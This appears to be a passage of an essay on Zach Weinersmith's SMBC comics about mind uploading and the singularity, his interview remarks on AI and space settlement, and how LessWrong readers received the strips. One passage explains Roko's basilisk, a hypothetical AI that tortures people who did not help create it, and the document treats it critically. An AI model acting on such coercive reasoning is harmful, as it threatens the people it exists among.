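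Both accusations have some merit. A person who thinks the copy would lack something essential, even though it matches the original in every respect, does seem to believe in a soul. So does a person who thinks one particular self will travel to the machine while the brain stays behind. The information view avoids this charge by giving up the idea that a self travels, but it then offers less than heaven does, because believers in heaven expect to get there themselves.

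### Damned souls and a punishing machine

Language Log's *Where the magic happens* (2019) reproduces a strip of 18 August 2019 in which, according to the post's commenters, damned souls do the work that passes for Google's AI. The hovertext reads, "Later, Amazon conquered Heaven and we got The Cloud."

Weinersmith turns eternal punishment and eternal reward into server capacity here. The joke takes the claim that a machine can answer questions as a mind does and explains it by putting suffering minds inside the machine. Language Log considered the idea obvious in retrospect but apparently new, though its commenters found precedents. In Vinge's 1999 novel *A Deepness in the Sky*, a neurological treatment turns people into tireless drones whose work looks like AI to the user, and in Charles Stross's Laundry novels people bind demons to do such jobs. Another commenter said the arrangement already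 existed as Mechanical Turk, Amazon's service for farming out small tasks to people, and added that treating AIs this way would be just as immoral. The same objection applies to uploaded minds if they are people. The customer who owes seven years of servitude before seeing Mars is in much the same position as the damned.

Weinersmith has also drawn a strip on Roko's basilisk, which a wiki article titled *SMBC* lists among the comic's highlights. According to *Roko’s basilisk*, an explanatory page from the LessWrong community, a user called Roko proposed the idea there in 2010. Roko argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but had not worked to bring it into existence. The idea is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument would supposedly put you in danger. People who never heard of the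 AI would be safe, much as some Christians hold that God will not condemn those who never had the chance to hear the gospel.

The title of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a paper that treats such thought experiments as implicit religion, refers to Blaise Pascal's older argument that if there is any chance God exists, the infinite reward for believing outweighs any finite loss. The basilisk replaces the reward with a punishment, and if the torture is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify a lifetime of obedience. Both arguments fail because there might instead be a god who punishes people for betting on religion, or an AI that tortures those who helped to build it, so such threats can't show which choice is better. LessWrong's users mostly rejected Roko's argument for a different reason. Once the AI existed, torturing people would not make it exist any earlier, so it would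 have no real reason to carry out the threat.

### Does the resemblance matter?

The phrase "rapture of the nerds" appears in none of the transcripts of these strips. Weinersmith makes only the comparison, and he is hardly saving his religious jokes for technologists. As SF Encyclopedia records, he had enough of them by 2014 to fill a collection, *Religion: Ruining Everything Since 4004 B.C.*

Carrico (2007), in *The Singularity Won't Save You*, makes the comparison seriously. The title comes from a proposed bumper sticker modelled on an existing one that read "The Rapture Is Not an Exit Strategy". Carrico complains that believers in the singularity expect to be saved, which gives them an excuse to bypass democratic politics. When asked who will control a superintelligence, some answer that it will be benevolent, which makes it a saviour. Others answer that the danger is too urgent for public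 debate and that a technical elite must act for everybody, which makes the believers themselves the saviours.

In the discussion that prompted the piece, Michael Anissimov argued for the believers that smarter beings would devise better ways to run a sustainable civilisation, including fusion power and solar panels in space, and would do it much faster than the most competent humans. Carrico replied that people are already clever enough to solve such problems, but that greedy and short-sighted politics stop them, and "Robot Gods" would not change that.

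Neither the forecast's likeness to religion nor the psychology of the people who believe it can settle whether machines will keep improving themselves. People prayed for deliverance from plague for centuries before there were antibiotics, and the antibiotics worked. Hughes accepts that transhumanism has religious ancestry and remains a transhumanist. Kurzweil's forecasts also differ from belief in Heaven because they come with dates and measurable quantities that anyone can check.

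The resemblance is still a reason to be cautious about the believers. A prediction that its audience will live forever will attract people who want it to be true, and many earlier groups were certain of a date that passed without the event they expected. The believers' confidence should therefore count for less than their evidence. Carrico's political objection does not depend on the resemblance. It would hold even if every forecast came true, because somebody would still own the servers. Weinersmith's jokes about Amazon and the seven years of servitude concern roughly this problem.

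## What Weinersmith says outside the strips, and how readers took them

### On AI

Weinersmith has argued both for and against living forever in his strips, so they don't show what he believes. His most recent direct statements on AI come from a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast about large problems facing humanity. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, had invited him to talk about settling space, and she asked whether millions of copies of a human-level AI might solve the problems involved much sooner than he expected.

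Weinersmith said he was excited about AI, and he took seriously the scenario in which everything changes completely in twenty years, conceding that some of what he had written about space would then be wrong. AI had become so strange that he felt he had no "prediction capacity" for the next five years, at least for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. This is a more modest claim than Vinge's that nobody could see past a certain event, since Weinersmith spoke only of his own ability to predict the years to 2029, the year Kurzweil gives for human-level AI.

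He then asked what people would want from such machines. The lowest estimate he had found for a self-sufficient Mars settlement was 100,000 people, and it assumed big advances in AI and robotics, which Weinersmith pictured as the equivalent of 100 robot butlers for every settler. People with that much help would have no urgent reason to leave Earth, and Mars would become "the aesthetic choice of an advanced humanity". He said he would probably stay at home in his orchard, "being fanned and fed cupcakes".

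He also doubted that better technology would make people safer. An object moving at three kilometres per second carries about as much energy as its own weight in TNT. An object in low orbit moves more than twice as fast and carries more than four times as much, because energy rises with the square of speed. If AI helps to build better rockets, more governments, companies and rich individuals will be able to move heavy objects at such speeds. Strip 2138, published thirteen years earlier, also shows the dangers of technology growing as technology advances.

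Weinersmith was torn about regulating AI. He wondered whether a robot would have to start killing people before anyone wrote rules, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on space law after their nuclear tests in space had frightened everyone, including themselves. But he also warned against regulating before anyone knows what needs regulating.

Asked what excited him most about the future, Weinersmith chose faster productivity growth, perhaps driven by AI. He compared growth of 1.5 per cent a year with 3 per cent. Over eighty years, the first multiplies productivity by about 3.3 and the second by about 10.6. His example of how much can change in a lifetime was his great-grandmother, who was born in 1900, grew up on a farm that may not have had a tractor, and lived to see rockets reach space. Another lifetime of that much change would be enormous by ordinary standards, but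 Kurzweil predicts far more, with minds growing millions of times more powerful. As an artist, Weinersmith found it "a little creepy" to watch AI approach his own career. He added that it was coming for everyone else too, and that if he lost his job he might spend more time in his rose garden.

He has said much less about uploading. When Rodriguez raised the possibility of sending digital minds into space, Weinersmith said he had not thought about it much. He doubts that humans with "three-pound brains" will ever reach other stars, unless they go as the pets of some future intelligence. He called digital minds "a way to go, I guess" if the aim is simply to have minds there, though he did not know whether more minds would be better. None of this commits him to uploading, since a digital mind could be an AI that was never a person.

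Weinersmith came closer to the subject while arguing about economics. He said that growth measures value, which depends on what people feel something is worth, so growth need not stop when raw materials run short. As an extreme case, he imagined putting everybody's brain into virtual reality, where their lives could hold unlimited value. He called this weird and "kind of sad". That reaction is a matter of taste and doesn't address whether an upload would be conscious or the same person as the original. He seems to have said nothing directly about Kurzweil, life extension or a date for the singularity, so the strips are the only source on those subjects.

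### How the Weinersmiths test a promise

Weinersmith has written two books about future technology with his wife, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith. *Soonish* (2017) covers ten technologies that, according to its subtitle, will "improve and/or ruin everything". One is the brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a machine. Vinge listed a close enough interface as one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. But such a device doesn't need to hold a copy of the mind, so an interest in it doesn't show what someone thinks about uploading.

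*A City on Mars* (2023) shows more clearly how the couple judge grand promises. SF Encyclopedia describes the book as an "informed sceptical view" of space settlement, and it won a Hugo Award and the Royal Society's science book prize. The Weinersmiths started it because the price of reaching orbit had fallen by about three quarters in ten years and settlement looked close. About two years into the research, they had changed their minds on so many points that they changed the thesis to a sceptical one and began calling themselves "space bastards".

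They usually start by comparing the promise with a dull alternative on Earth. Advocates of space-based solar power point out that a panel in space collects perhaps ten times as much energy as one on the ground. Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that launching a kilogramme costs about $2,000 and a panel weighs about 20 kilogrammes. At that rate, launching one panel costs about $40,000, enough to buy far more than ten panels for a desert in New Mexico. The plan made some sense in the 1970s, when panels were so expensive that each had to produce as much as possible. He calls it "a kind of zombie idea" because people kept repeating it after panels became cheap.

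They also look for steps the enthusiasts have skipped. Cheap rockets solve the problem of getting to Mars, but a lasting settlement needs children who can grow up there and have children of their own. Nobody has spent more than 437 days in space at a stretch, and there is almost no evidence about how low gravity would affect a growing child. Settlers would also need food. In the best experiment so far, Biosphere 2, eight people lived for two years in a sealed 3.14-acre greenhouse in Arizona. They spent most of their time producing food, lost a lot of weight and split into two factions that stopped speaking. At that ratio, a million settlers would need about 390,000 acres of greenhouse, roughly twice the size of Singapore.

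Finally, they ask who would be in charge. Weinersmith complains that there is "a lot of work on the shape of the rocket nozzle" and too little on municipal government. An early Mars base might well resemble a company town, where one employer owns the housing and the shops. A miner who quit on Earth could take a train out, but a worker on Mars might have to wait months for a ship while relying on the employer for air. Weinersmith had already joked about this kind of power in 2019, with a customer who has to work for seven years before seeing Disneyland Mars.

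Most of the book's objections are about Mars, where the soil contains chemicals that disrupt the thyroid and help is six months away. They have no bearing on whether a program can improve its own design, so the book is not a verdict on AI. Weinersmith shares Silicon Valley's belief in progress, and he says that anyone who denies the recent revolution in rocketry is close to believing a conspiracy theory. When Rodriguez asked whether Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos meant what they said about space, Weinersmith replied that he would sooner defend the view that they were "serious believers" who were missing part of the puzzle.

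Some of his tests would still be useful for judging forecasts of a singularity. By his account, the price of reaching orbit fell by 90 to 99 per cent from 1957 to about 1970, barely changed for more than forty years, and began to fall quickly again around 2015. Anyone who extended the curve in 1970 would have been wrong for decades, and a prediction in 2010 that the price had flattened for good would have failed within a few years. In discussing greenhouses, Weinersmith also points out that some research cannot be hurried, because an ecosystem develops at "the speed of saplings". A superhuman AI could design better experiments on orchards but would still have to wait for the trees to grow, which is a reason to expect uneven progress after an intelligence explosion.

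EconTalk's *Space Age Utopianism*, another podcast interview, lists the danger of "all-encompassing utopianism" among its topics. Someone who distrusts utopias in general would presumably also distrust a heaven inside a computer. But the interview was about space, and Weinersmith's remarks to Rodriguez show that he makes an exception for AI, or at least suspends judgement.

### How he finds the jokes

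Weinersmith's working habits are another reason not to treat a strip as a considered opinion. In Symmetry's *Jokes for nerds* (2014), he says his comic was "straight comedy" until about 2007, when he suddenly wanted to know how DNA works and bought a stack of textbooks. He later took a few semesters of physics, which left him with "three-eighths of a physics degree". He finds that the funniest ideas come just as he is learning a subject and stop coming once a person knows it thoroughly. A strip about uploading may therefore record his first impressions of the subject.

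He also likes to argue for things he does not believe. In 2013 he started the Festival of Bad Ad Hoc Hypotheses, where speakers compete to make the best serious case for a ridiculous idea. It grew out of a strip about the evolutionary advantages of aerodynamic babies. He tells speakers to leave out jokes because the humor should come from the argument itself. Many of his comics work the same way, so a careful argument in one of them for or against immortality is weak evidence of his opinion.

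His method also leaves him open to correction by people who know a subject better. He told Symmetry that a person who mentions a few facts about a subject gets credit for knowing all of it. But some readers who had spent years thinking about the singularity assumed he knew little about it.

### Readers who took the singularity seriously

Many of these readers were on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss superhuman AI as a practical problem. In *Comic about the Singularity*, one user complained that Weinersmith had not read the right essays. That user read SMBC regularly and called it very funny, and the complaint may have been partly a joke about how much reading the forum expected of people, though out of context it sounds like a believer offended by a joke.

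Another reader found the strip, from January 2010, "quite (half unintentionally) insightful". The compliment is a little condescending, since it credits Weinersmith with a good point but doubts that he knew he was making it. Others enjoyed the strip, and one was glad of a change from the forum's heavier posts. The main complaint was that a link to a comic did not deserve its own discussion. One reader was harsher about another webcomic, *Pictures for Sad Children*, recalling that its joke about the singularity "made me facepalm pretty damn hard".

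That October, a LessWrong user asked others to help with public relations by collecting references to the singularity in popular culture and noting whether each was serious or meant as ridicule. One reader replied with a list of SMBC strips that eventually grew to about fifty, ranging from the comic's earliest years to autumn 2011.

Fewer than half of these strips are about the future of technology. Several of those are about death and longer lives, and others are about post-scarcity or the risks of new inventions. One is about the ethics of using animals to develop transhumanist technologies. In another, as the reader understood it, someone running a simulation of our world causes a disastrous singularity and makes it look like humanity's fault. The rest are about free will, decision theory, bad reasoning and similar subjects that the forum liked to discuss.

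The reader said that two strips "uncritically" presented common confusions about free will, and that one of them added a confusion about quantum physics in the brain. In the reader's view, another strip, and possibly a second, uncritically divided knowledge into the certain and the uncertain, and one more seemed to get quantum entanglement badly wrong. The reader used the word "mocks" for only two strips. One made fun of academic philosophy, which LessWrong's users often did themselves. The other made fun of the idea that medical expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's diagnosis, could be effective. The reader called that idea "absurd", probably sarcastically, to suggest that Weinersmith had picked a bad target.

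A reader who was asked to look for ridicule went through about fifty strips and described none of them as mocking the singularity or transhumanists. This is better evidence than the scattered praise, because the reader was willing to criticise. But it is still the judgement of one fan, who chose strips that touched on the forum's interests and may have forgiven jokes that an outsider would find cruel.

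Sympathetic readers could also find more in a strip than Weinersmith had put there. When somebody presented the strip about looping wrenches as a discussion of self-improving AI, another reader objected that it only alluded to the idea, and that anyone who didn't already know the concept would fail to see what the comic was about. Either Weinersmith was writing for people who knew the theory, or those people read it into the strip.

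### Whose importance is deflated?

SF Encyclopedia's entry covers the whole comic, and its author had no stake in the singularity. It describes SMBC as tending to deflate "human aspirations and self-importance". Deflating aspirations affects transhumanists differently from deflating self-importance, though they might seem an obvious target because few people have larger aspirations.

Transhumanists reject self-importance, the belief that people are special as they are. They want to improve human bodies and minds because they think both are badly limited. When the robot mother laughs at the idea of a heaven for people, or the copying service finds that most lives compress very well, the joke is on ordinary human pride. A transhumanist could laugh too, and agree that human bodies and brains need replacing. Vinge's comparison of people with rabbits deflates human self-importance as much as anything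 in the comic.

Kurzweil promises that people will share in the superhuman intelligence, but in one strip they don't, and the machines merely keep their programmers busy. The programmers, however, are not transhumanists, just people doing a normal job who overestimate how much they are needed. To mock transhumanists in particular, Weinersmith would have to make them look ridiculous for their beliefs, for instance by having the promised machine never arrive. In the strips about junk code, robot heaven and compressed lives, the machines work, and the people who look foolish would look just as foolish if they had never heard of the singularity.

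The encyclopedia's list of subjects that Weinersmith examines "mercilessly" includes economics, linguistics, philosophy, physics, psychology, religion and sex, but not transhumanism. He also makes fun of science. The 2014 collection of his religious jokes had a companion called *Science: Ruining Everything Since 1543*.
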